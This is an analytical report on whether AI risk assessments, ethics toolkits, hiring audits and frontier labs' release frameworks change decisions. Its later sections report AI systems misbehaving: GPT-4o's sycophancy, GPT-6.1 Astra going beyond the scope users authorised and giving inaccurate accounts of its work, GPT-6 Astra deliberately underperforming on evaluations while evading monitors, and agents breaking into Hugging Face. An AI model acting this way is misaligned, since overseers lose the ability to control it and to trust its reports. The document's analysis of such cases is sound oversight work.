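| 6 October | | ICO threatens to stop My AI using UK users' data |
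| 22 November | Fifth version | |
| 18–22 December | | New privacy notice appears in the app |

Between the two launches, more than a third of My AI's daily users in the UK were aged 13 to 17. In each of the first four versions of its assessment, Snap graded the risk to this group as "high", even after its safeguards, and marked it "accepted". Article 36 required Snap to consult the ICO before starting because the remaining risk was high, but Snap did not do so.

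Snap later said the entry was a mistake. A senior executive gave a signed statement that the remaining risk to teenagers had been judged medium at meetings on 22 to 24 February, and that staff had copied the error from one version to the next. The ICO accepted this, but remarked that such an important error had gone unnoticed four times in a process Snap called rigorous.

If Snap's explanation is right, it made the decision to launch in the meetings, and the form recorded that decision wrongly. Snap also kept more detailed risk reviews in other internal documents, so the thin assessment doesn't prove that nobody had thought about the risks. But the entry that should have stopped the launch didn't affect it. If Snap had published the form, an outsider could have spotted the problem in minutes. When the ICO first asked informally to see it, Snap declined, saying that it was a "live document".

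The fifth version was far more thorough. Snap traced how data moved step by step between itself, OpenAI and Microsoft, which supplied the advertisements, and stated how long it kept each kind of data. It described seven risks, gave reasons for its gradings, and considered alternative safeguards. The earlier versions had graded risks in one word without giving reasons, and the first two had no safeguards specifically for teenagers.

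The product changed less. Two changes can be dated with some confidence:

- Snap rewrote the notice that users see when they first open My AI. An earlier notice had told them not to share confidential or sensitive information, but Snap had moved that warning to a support page in May 2023.
- By February 2024, parents could switch My AI off on a teenager's account. Before that, Snap's parental controls let them see only whether the teenager was using it.

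Both came after the ICO's threat, so the threat probably did more to cause them than the assessment did. Snap may have planned the parental switch anyway. Other safeguards in the fifth version were at least partly in place already. For example, Snap listed sending OpenAI's model an indication of whether a user was under 18, but it had told the ICO in July that it was passing on this kind of information. My AI still carried advertisements, and Snap still kept most conversations until users deleted them or closed their accounts.

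Detailed reasoning also left room for judgement in the gradings. Snap graded the likelihood of teenagers seeing unsuitable content "probable" and the severity "significant", and rated the overall risk "high". It gave the same two grades for users sharing sensitive data, such as health details, but rated the overall risk "medium". There may be a good reason for the difference, since "probable" in the second case seems to describe the sharing, not any resulting harm. Even so, the overall rating can depend heavily on exactly what an organisation chooses to grade.

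The ICO closed the case in May 2024 without ordering any change to My AI. It found that Snap's fifth assessment, which came almost nine months after the first launch, met the legal requirements. But it expressly didn't endorse Snap's conclusions, such as the view that people would be more cautious with a chatbot than with a search engine, and it made no finding on whether Snap kept data for too long. The ICO's *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024) told companies to deal with the risks of generative AI before bringing products to market.

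### Canada's score

Canada's federal government links safeguards to a score, whereas the GDPR lets an organisation choose its own. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, introduced with a 2019 directive on automated decisions, is a questionnaire for departments that want software to make or support decisions about people, such as who gets a visa. Each answer carries points, and the percentage of the maximum score places the system in one of four levels. Systems above 50% fall into the top two levels, where the directive requires a human to make the final decision. Departments must also publish the results.

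This avoids one weakness of Snap's form. A department whose system is rated at a high level can't just write "accepted" next to the risk, because the score triggers specific duties.

But a department can lower its risk score by earning points for measures that reduce risk, such as consulting experts and documenting how it tests data. If it earns at least 80% of those points, the tool takes 15% off the score. A system at 55% then drops to about 47%, and a human no longer has to make the final decision. That may be reasonable if the measures make the software's errors rare, but a department that has only documented the measures well has used paperwork to avoid the safeguard most likely to catch a mistake.

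Departments answer the questions themselves, so they have the same temptation as a company deciding between "medium" and "high". Publishing the answers at least lets outsiders challenge them. To find out whether the threshold changes designs, a researcher could look for systems bunched just below 50%, then check whether the departments responsible had changed the software or only their answers.

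## Experiments and workplace studies of AI ethics toolkits

Canadian departments have to complete their questionnaire, but most AI developers have been free to choose how they examine the ethics of their own work. Companies, universities, charities and governments have offered them many tools for this. Researchers have asked practitioners about these tools in more than a hundred interview studies, but have run very few experiments.

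### From ethics codes to fairness software

The simplest tool is a code of ethics. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, adopted one in 1972 and updated it in 2018. It states principles and doesn't require developers to fill anything in.

A checklist turns principles into questions. The Data Ethics Canvas, from a British non-profit called the Open Data Institute, is a single page with 15 groups of two to five questions. One question is "How will data ethics issues be monitored, discussed and actioned?" Another is whether the team routinely incorporates ideas from people the project affects. A team could answer either question in one sentence, and an outsider would struggle to prove the answer wrong.

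Datasheets describe training data, the examples from which a model learns. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposed them because machine learning had no standard way to document a dataset. The dataset's creator explains why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it and what others should use it for. The creator also states whether anyone has analysed its effects on the people whose data it contains. A model card is a similar document for a finished model.

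Fairness toolkits, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360, are software that calculates how a model's results differ between groups, such as men and women. The developer still has to decide which kind of difference matters, although the toolkits look more objective than a checklist.

### What practitioners report

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys, 26 used workshops, and only two used controlled experiments.

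In earlier studies, many developers had never heard of fairness toolkits, and some thought their work raised no ethical issues. Since 2023, researchers have met more people with dedicated responsible AI jobs and more developers who routinely test for fairness. Recruiting keener participants may explain some of this change, but not all of it, because the 26 practitioners Vaast interviewed in both 2020 and 2023 also reported a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

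Some companies now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. Employees probably write more documents as a result, but by Goodhart's law they are likely to write some of them mainly to meet the target.

The complaints have changed less. More than 120 of the studies report that practitioners lack the expertise to do this work well, and more than 120 report that companies give it lower priority than building and releasing products. More than 100 describe tools that are too general for the product or the stage of development. Fairness teams often have to follow a product team's schedule, which leaves time only for superficial tests. In a survey reported in *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), 14 of the 22 respondents who put release deadlines first said that doing so interfered with ethical considerations.

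Practitioners also lack authority. Senior managers resist their advice when it would cost money or delay a launch. A few companies have set up review boards, but these often have no clear power over development. Some practitioners fear that their own procedures are becoming "check-the-box" exercises, and they mostly blame a lack of time and staff.

These reports are good evidence about working conditions but much weaker evidence that decisions changed. A team may write model cards without changing a model, and, as with environmental impact assessments, practitioners can only guess what they would have done otherwise.

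Comparing earlier and later studies doesn't show whether checklists change decisions, because much else changed over those years. Deng and colleagues report that companies invest in responsible AI partly because they expect regulation. A company that expects a new law might adopt a checklist and also make its product safer, without the checklist causing the improvement.

Most of the 161 studies also concern older kinds of AI, such as models that make predictions about people. Deng and colleagues are unsure whether the findings apply to generative AI and call for studies inside frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

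### Eleven dilemmas and the ACM code

Another weakness of interviews is that people might not remember the ethical decisions they made at work, or might not want to discuss them face to face. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) came to this conclusion after some pilot interviews for *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, so they ran an online experiment instead.

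Researchers gave 11 dilemmas to 63 students and 105 professional software developers in the United States. Each participant imagined having just joined a company as a lead developer. The researchers told about half of the participants, chosen at random, that the company's culture was built on the ACM code, and showed them a short version of the code. They told the others only that the culture was built on strong ethical standards.

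The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any dilemma. The table shows two dilemmas that resemble real scandals. In one, Volkswagen engineers programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. In the other, an engineer at the self-driving car company Waymo took its code home.

| Participants who said they would | With the ACM code | Without it |
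|---|---|---|
| Write test-evading software: students | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) |
| Write test-evading software: professionals | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |
| Take company data home on a personal drive: students | 0 of 29 | 1 of 34 (3%) |
| Take company data home on a personal drive: professionals | 5 of 49 (10%) | 6 of 56 (11%) |

The groups were too small to rule out a useful effect. In the dilemma about test-evading software, the 95% confidence interval for the difference among professionals runs from a decrease of about 13 percentage points with the code to an increase of 24. In the second dilemma, the code could do little to improve choices because nearly everyone already chose to stay late at the office.

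The comparison group had also just read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested whether the code adds anything to a general appeal to behave well. That is a harder test than comparing the code with no appeal at all. The result doesn't seem to be due to students not reading the code. Two students neither opened the full code nor spent at least thirty seconds on the page that introduced the company, and excluding them made no difference.

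The answers were also only intentions. Forty percent of the professionals said they would write the test-evading software, even though one might expect people to behave better in a questionnaire than at work, where they could lose their job for refusing.

The Volkswagen scandal may have influenced the students more than the code of ethics did. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal at the end had agreed to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers might make better decisions if they saw the parallel between their own choices and a well-known scandal. That would fit the experiments on diagnosis, where a list of specific diseases helped and general advice about bias didn't. But the study didn't assign students to learn about the scandal, and those who follow the news may differ in other ways. Students who had just agreed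 to write the software may also have been less willing to mention Volkswagen. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) pursues a similar idea, using "sticky stories" to engage practitioners who think responsible AI has nothing to do with them.

The result for the ACM code may not hold for every code. McNamara and colleagues cite several earlier experiments and surveys, mostly in business, in which people made fewer unethical choices when there was a code, along with two that found no effect.

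### Photographs for a jewellery chain

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested a more specific document, the datasheet. Boyd asked 23 machine learning practitioners and students to plan a project for a chain of jewellery shops. The chain wanted cameras to recognise repeat offenders and detect suspicious behaviour.

Every participant received a sample of 171 photographs that the chain might use to train the system. Boyd had chosen them so that about 71% showed men and 89% showed people who appeared to be white. A system trained on these photographs is likely to make more mistakes with women and people who aren't white, and those mistakes could bring the police. Eleven participants, picked at random, also got a datasheet stating that the data came mostly from white people and men, and that the people in the photographs had not necessarily consented.

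The participants worked for about 25 minutes while thinking aloud. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with general questions about their plan and ending with a direct one about ethical or legal issues. The table shows when each person first raised an ethical problem.

| First raised a problem | With a datasheet | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the ethics question | 1 | 3 |
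| When asked directly | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

This result is encouraging but far from conclusive. If datasheets had no effect, chance would still produce a gap of 7 to 4 or wider, in either direction, about 22% of the time. Only four of the seven were reading the datasheet when they raised their first problem. Boyd also ran the sessions in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when racial bias was already on many people's minds. The datasheet may therefore have had less effect than it would have had at another time.

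The recordings give a better idea of how a datasheet might work. One engineer read all of it in order, at first joking that much of it didn't matter for the task. The engineer then read that nobody had analysed the effects on the people pictured, and said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". Another was at first somewhat reassured that a datasheet existed, because this suggested that somebody had already discussed the concerns. That engineer went on to read it critically, but a busier one might have stopped there.

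Boyd couldn't compare decisions because few participants made any before the interview. The four participants who later considered looking for a different dataset all had the datasheet, but the one who considered stopping the project didn't have it.

Participants who noticed a problem also didn't always respond sensibly. One participant without a datasheet was worried about bias and looked for ways to darken the skin of the people in the existing photographs. A participant with a datasheet had the same idea but doubted it, because faces differ in more than colour.

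Datasheets are also likely to work less well outside the experiment. Boyd wrote the one used there and stated the dataset's main faults plainly. At a company, the author may want colleagues to use the data, or may not see what the questions are for. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* reports that 14 practitioners at a large technology company, who answered datasheet questions for the study, didn't connect the questions with responsible AI.

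Asking people directly about ethics might have much of the same effect as giving them a datasheet. By the end of the interview, every participant had raised at least one problem except one who had never opened the datasheet. Boyd suggests that managers could ask about ethics at irregular intervals, because people may eventually answer "no" automatically if the question comes up at every meeting.

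### How teams adapt and misuse the tools

According to Deng and colleagues, a 2020 study by Madaio and others found that developers rarely used fairness checklists in their daily work. By 2024, Madaio and others had found data scientists and product managers who rewrote the items for their own products and built them into their routines. Rewriting is probably necessary, since a fairness question written for a hiring model may make little sense for a chatbot, but it also lets teams decide how hard the items are to satisfy.

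Users of the Data Ethics Canvas adapt it too. Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl (2025) interviewed 22 of them for *Brokering Ethics*. One skipped the privacy questions because the work concerned environmental data, which seems reasonable. Another found nothing in the canvas about the environmental impact of AI models, so a team could have answered every question and still missed that impact.

Some of these users did report changed decisions. Two said the Canvas had helped stop projects by showing they were too risky. Five said it had helped projects go ahead, because teams could see ways to deal with their concerns. These accounts are hard to check because the researchers didn't ask for details of particular projects, so that people would talk freely. Most interviewees were also champions of the tool, and seven worked for the institute that publishes it. People who ran workshops with the Canvas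 often didn't know whether anyone had acted on the results, and nobody had formally evaluated whether it led to change. One user complained that it identifies risks but "doesn't link to the enforcement work".

This lack of evaluation is common. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) found that researchers mostly evaluate such tools by asking whether people find them usable. People won't keep using a tool they find confusing, but a very usable checklist may also let a team finish quickly and carry on as planned.

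Fairness software can make things worse if developers don't understand the numbers it reports. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A model selects 40 men and 24 women, all of them qualified.

| Measure | Men | Women | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of qualified applicants selected ("equal opportunity") | 40/50 = 80% | 24/30 = 80% | 1.0 |
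| Share of all applicants selected ("disparate impact") | 40/100 = 40% | 24/100 = 24% | 0.6 |

The model looks perfectly fair on the first measure and quite unfair on the second. Both calculations are correct, but the first is a good measure only if the company judged fairly who was qualified, which the software can't check. Deng and colleagues report that many developers don't understand the difference between the two measures.

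Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) asked whether fairness toolkits encourage "a checkbox culture". They found that many practitioners ran every measure in the toolkit without knowing what each one meant, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. With enough measures, a developer can usually find one that makes the model look fair, much as a manager can choose weights to suit a decision. Agreeing on the measure before testing would prevent this, but the developer would have to understand the measures first.

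People also make mistakes in good faith. In a 2022 study, some developers tried to prevent sex discrimination by deleting the column that recorded sex. But a model can often infer sex from other information, such as job history, and without the column developers can no longer easily test for discrimination. In a 2020 study, data scientists trusted charts they didn't fully understand and used them to explain away suspicious behaviour by a model. The charts may have changed a decision for the worse by making the data scientists less likely to investigate.

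In *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice*, Hollanek, Vignali and colleagues (2025) argue that the checklist is the wrong format because compliance experts often write checklists in language that other departments can't follow, so developers bypass or underestimate important decisions. They also say ethics tools are rarely used in industry. Deng and colleagues found instead that use has grown, but people who agree to interviews about responsible AI are probably more likely than most to use such tools.

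Hollanek, Pi and colleagues (2025) worked with an Italian AI company to build a toolkit for complying with the EU's AI Act. The toolkit, described in *The EU AI Act in Development Practice*, replaces the checklist with seven areas that a team revisits throughout a project. In the first, the team must justify using AI at all and compare it with the alternatives. Many ethics tools don't ask whether to use the technology, and the State Department likewise never considered whether a passport needed a radio chip. A team that asks early can still drop the project before spending much on it. But a product manager whose job is to build an AI system has a reason to say that AI is justified, and changing the format doesn't remove that incentive.

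### New York's hiring audits

New York City prescribes the measure employers must use. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

For a tool that selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. The women in the example above would have a ratio of 0.6. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish the 0.6 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might face a discrimination claim under another.

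Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The city's rules cover a tool that produces a score only if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. An employer that gives the score 51% of the weight and an interview 49% therefore needs an audit, but it could avoid one by giving each 50%, and it would hire almost exactly the same people. An employer that would rather not publish an audit can easily change the weights, which outsiders can't see.

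For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Wright and colleagues point out that nobody outside a company can tell whether the other employers were breaking the law, had no such tool, or used one but decided that the law didn't apply to it.

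Nearly all the ratios in the published audits were above 0.8. Most hiring software may meet that standard, or employers may have fixed their tools before the audit, which would be a success for the law. But employers with worse results had a strong reason to decide that the law didn't cover them.

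## Decisions made in frontier model release reviews

The leading AI developers' safety frameworks set capability levels at which the developer must act, whereas New York's law sets no score at which an employer must stop using a hiring tool. However, each developer writes its own framework and judges its own models. OpenAI and Anthropic have described several release decisions in enough detail to ask what would have happened without a review.

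### From a test to a release

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI takes a new frontier model through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests of dangerous abilities on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, so that the results show what a determined attacker might get out of it. They decide in advance what score would suggest that the model has crossed a threshold.
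2. The Safety Advisory Group reads the results. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial run by outsiders.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a report on its safeguards. They list the ways severe harm could happen, what would prevent each one, how well it works and how much risk remains.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more tests of the safeguards, or proposes stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
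5. OpenAI's leaders make the decision, and a committee of the board oversees them.

Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it can, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI cannot release a model rated High until the safeguards are good enough. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must also halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

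Failing any one of these criteria blocks release, and a good result on another can't make up for it, but OpenAI's staff still have a lot of discretion. Test scores inform the group's finding but don't determine it, and the framework doesn't set a numerical limit on how much risk may remain. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, calls it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" against misuse. The group also tries to recommend measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so it will usually prefer adding a safeguard to refusing release.

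OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and judge that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal obligations in May, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. The company tests models regularly so that it gets a warning before a model reaches one. Once a model reaches a threshold, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company's governance body must accept the safety case before release.

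Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to hold back any model that crossed a threshold until the required safeguards were ready. The third version, from February 2026, dropped much of that promise. Anthropic now publishes regular reports arguing that its models' risks are under control, and separately lists what it thinks the whole industry should do. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decisions, and this arrangement leaves more to their judgement than a fixed minimum standard would.

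### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's framework sets a threshold for a danger only if it could cause severe harm that would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Many of the ways a chatbot can treat people badly don't meet this standard. For this reason, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework on April 15, 2025, and left persuasion largely to its usage policies and its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. The Model Spec also discouraged sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily), but the release process included no test for it.

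Nine days later, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of what went wrong.

The update combined several changes, meant partly to make better use of feedback and of the model's memory of past conversations. During training, OpenAI rewards a model for good answers, calculating the reward from several signals with different weights. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

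The table shows the checks that OpenAI ran before launches at the time.

| Check | Result for the update | Could it stop the launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | It informed the decision |
| Small trial with real users | Users seemed to like the model | It informed the decision, and persuaded OpenAI to launch |
| Experts chatting with the model ("vibe checks") | Some felt its behaviour was slightly off | It informed the decision |
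| Safety tests, mostly for harm by malicious users | No problem reported | Yes |
| Tests for false statements and deception | Not reported | Rarely, because OpenAI used them more to track progress |
| Test for sycophancy | None existed | No |

OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but none of this had become part of the launch process. The expert testers didn't name sycophancy either, and some were more worried about a change in the model's tone. OpenAI had to weigh good metrics against the testers' vague unease, and it relied on the metrics.

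The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

OpenAI would presumably have launched the same update without a review, so the review did not change the decision. It may even have made the launch easier, because the good scores gave OpenAI a reason to discount its own testers.

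A sycophancy test might not have stopped the launch. OpenAI already had tests for deception, which seldom blocked a launch. OpenAI would probably have treated a bad sycophancy score the same way, weighing it against a trial in which users were happy. Swedish surgeons likewise usually went ahead with the operation when told that the antibiotic dose was incomplete.

OpenAI caught the model's flattery by watching real users after the launch. That worked tolerably well, although some people may have acted on bad advice in the meantime. Finding out after launch that a model helps people make biological weapons would be far more dangerous.

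OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call" and promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block future launches. It said it would do this even when user trials looked good, relying on testers' impressions if necessary. This formally gave the testers' "vibe checks" the authority they had lacked in April. OpenAI also said it was adding tests for sycophancy.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

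Seventeen months after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI did hold back a model because of its behaviour. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that on September 28, 2026, the company confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One measured whether it stayed within the scope the user had authorised, and the other measured whether it accurately reported what it had done.

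Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had also become more persistent in completing its tasks. People want persistence in an agent they leave to work alone, but a persistent agent will also meet more restrictions that it could get around. If it then gives a false account of its work, the user may never find out.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, attributed the decision to these alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer and users intend. The Preparedness Framework doesn't set a threshold for alignment, only for three other areas. It does ask for safeguards against a misaligned model once the model's cyber capability is High or Critical, so the poor scores could have mattered under it as well. But the decision more closely fits OpenAI's 2025 promise to block launches over deception. It also more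 closely fits a change from that August, when, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company introduced alignment tests that models had to pass before most of its staff could use them as coding agents.

OpenAI hasn't published the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet. If each model had to do at least as well as the one before it, the standard was high, because OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. A rule like that would be harder to meet after a good model than after a bad one.

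OpenAI doesn't apply such a rule to everything. When it released GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The model had more control over its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read for signs of trouble. When staff pushed it to evade those monitors in tests, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected. OpenAI released it anyway, noting that staff had mostly told the model to evade monitoring in these tests, and that it broke security restrictions less often than its predecessor overall. The decline in monitorability only informed the decision on GPT-6 Astra, whereas a decline in honest reporting seems to have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

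Without the alignment tests, OpenAI would very probably have launched GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The company had planned a launch date, and Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was expected to be a major improvement at working without human help. Other explanations for the cancellation are possible, but they don't fit as well.

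Commercial timing probably made it easier for OpenAI to drop GPT-6.1 Astra, but it was not a reason to drop it. Gangwar points out that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in the same month and two other GPT-6 models the week before. A company that has just launched three models can skip an upgrade more easily than one with nothing new to sell.

Politics and publicity are harder to rule out as motives. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, and the industry was under pressure to show restraint. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document safety before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. However, OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it, so it didn't choose the timing unless it arranged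 the leak.

The most serious rival explanation is that OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer. After that, OpenAI's managers might have refused to release a model that tended to exceed its authority even without a written criterion. So there is good evidence that the test results changed the decision, but much less evidence that the written promise did.

News reports also disagree about whether OpenAI cancelled the model or delayed it. If OpenAI retrains the model and releases it later under another number, that would still be a changed decision, because users would get a different model from the one planned for October.

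### Claude Opus 4

When the problem is a dangerous capability, developers have usually added safeguards or restricted access instead of cancelling the release. This makes sense, because a developer can keep hacking tools away from criminals by checking who its customers are. But checking customers does little good if the model exceeds its instructions, because that can happen to honest users too.

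When Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its tests couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at the time required a package of safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, for any model that crossed this threshold. The package included filters to block dangerous questions about weapons and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it applied the package as a precaution and released the model. It credited the policy in the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model.

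On the same day, Anthropic released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, without the Level 3 package. The difference in safeguards matched the results of the capability tests. Outside pressure can't easily explain it, because Anthropic faced the same politicians, competitors and journalists with both models.

Sensible engineers might have protected the stronger model more carefully without any policy. Anthropic had also been developing its filters for months, so they were available when needed. But Anthropic may have developed them because of the policy, in which case the review had an effect before it took place. The case is fairly good evidence that a threshold changed the safeguards, but there is no sign that it changed whether Anthropic released the model.

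### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the general public, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave access to a limited group of companies and other organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems.

This restriction was stricter than the one on Opus 4, but Anthropic stated in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it. The policy had no formal threshold for hacking ability. Anthropic's leaders relied on their own judgement, so the decision is poor evidence that safety frameworks change releases.

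The testing may still have contributed. In an April 8 blog post, *Dario's weird race to the top*, Bau (2026) argues that Anthropic saw the risk because it had been looking for it. A company that didn't routinely test for dangerous abilities might have learned about them from its customers. Bau also points out that Anthropic paused when there was "real money to be made" from coding agents, which counts against a purely commercial motive.

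Restricting a model can also have commercial benefits. Announcing that a model is too dangerous for general release advertises its abilities, and a restricted programme can build relationships with large customers. A developer short of computing power may prefer to have fewer users. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much these considerations influenced its decision, but it could have acted on any of them without a framework.

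Governments can also stop a model that a company is willing to offer. In June 2026 Anthropic's Fable model was offline for at least a week. *AI 173 AI pauses*, an online commentary, reports that the Trump administration wanted Anthropic to fix a flaw that let users bypass the model's safeguards before the model came back online. It argues that no fix is possible, because a model that can repair a security flaw has to understand it well enough to help an attacker. The decision was part of AI politics and provides little evidence about release reviews.

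### GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had a written threshold for cyberattack capability when one of its models, Astra, became very good at cyberattacks. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) announced that OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had reached this threshold, called Critical. The company paused internal work on Astra wherever that work didn't yet meet new security controls, such as isolated testing environments and encryption of the model.

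OpenAI reported on August 18 that many Astra training and testing jobs were still on hold under these measures. The new monitoring system needed about 20% as much computing power as the work it was checking. OpenAI restarted a large training run on August 28, announced on September 1 that Astra was Critical, and released it on September 3, 27 days after the first warning.

At release, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to admit more defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI accepted that this restriction would hinder legitimate customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that it would prevent some businesses and agencies from using the model to fix their own security weaknesses.

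OpenAI writes in the system card that the framework required safeguards even for Astra's internal use. But OpenAI's actions don't perfectly match the framework's text, which requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI halted the work that fell short of its new controls and continued some of the work that met them. That is consistent with the framework if the controls announced on August 7 count as the specified safeguards, but in that case the framework didn't require OpenAI to stop any work that already met them.

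In 2025 OpenAI also said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On August 18, when Astra may already have reached that level, OpenAI was still planning the update. Staff therefore had to work out what a Critical model needed while a possibly Critical model was waiting for release, which is when the pressure to accept weaker requirements is strongest.

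Under the framework, staff are expected to use their judgement to set a minimum level of effectiveness for each safeguard. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But its announcement gave no minimum, so readers can tell that Astra did better than Sol on this test, but not whether it did well enough.

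A refusal rate of 91.5% can sound safer than it is. If an attacker made ten attempts like those in the test, and each had the same independent chance of success, the probability that at least one would work is

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI chose difficult ones for the test. It also has other protections, such as classifiers that block harmful requests and closer monitoring of risky accounts. Still, the refusal rate alone could not have justified the release. The Safety Advisory Group had to judge all the safeguards together, and outsiders can't easily repeat that judgement.

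OpenAI would probably have put some limits on customers' access even without the framework, though the Critical rating may have made them stricter. It had been strengthening its cyber safeguards with each launch since February, and Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview had set an example. The Hugging Face incident could explain why OpenAI isolated its training environments, but it explains the limits on access less well, because no customer was involved.

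The Mythos Preview and Astra cases weaken the idea that written criteria lead to more cautious decisions. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public without having a cyber threshold, while OpenAI, which had one, released Astra to the public within a month of suspecting that the model had crossed it. The models and their safeguards were different, so OpenAI may well have been right to release Astra. But a threshold can also make release easier, because it gives the company a list of requirements and lets it say that the model has passed once it has met them.

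### Anthropic's November delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the aim was to let safety and security measures keep pace with development. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a more specific reason: Anthropic had found that its misuse classifiers, which detect and block harmful requests, were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

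The pause was to last six more weeks, until about January 11, or longer if Anthropic wasn't satisfied by then. The company also restricted its employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring.

Anthropic appears to have applied a blocking criterion here. It compared a safeguard with a standard, found the safeguard inadequate and postponed the launch. Without the standard, the launch would presumably have gone ahead, since Amodei writes that the pause pushed back some launches. But in the passages Johnson quotes, Amodei appeals to what Anthropic believes such models require, without naming the Responsible Scaling Policy. He also gives no test result or target for the classifiers. The standard could be a number staff agreed in advance or a judgement Anthropic's leaders reached that month.

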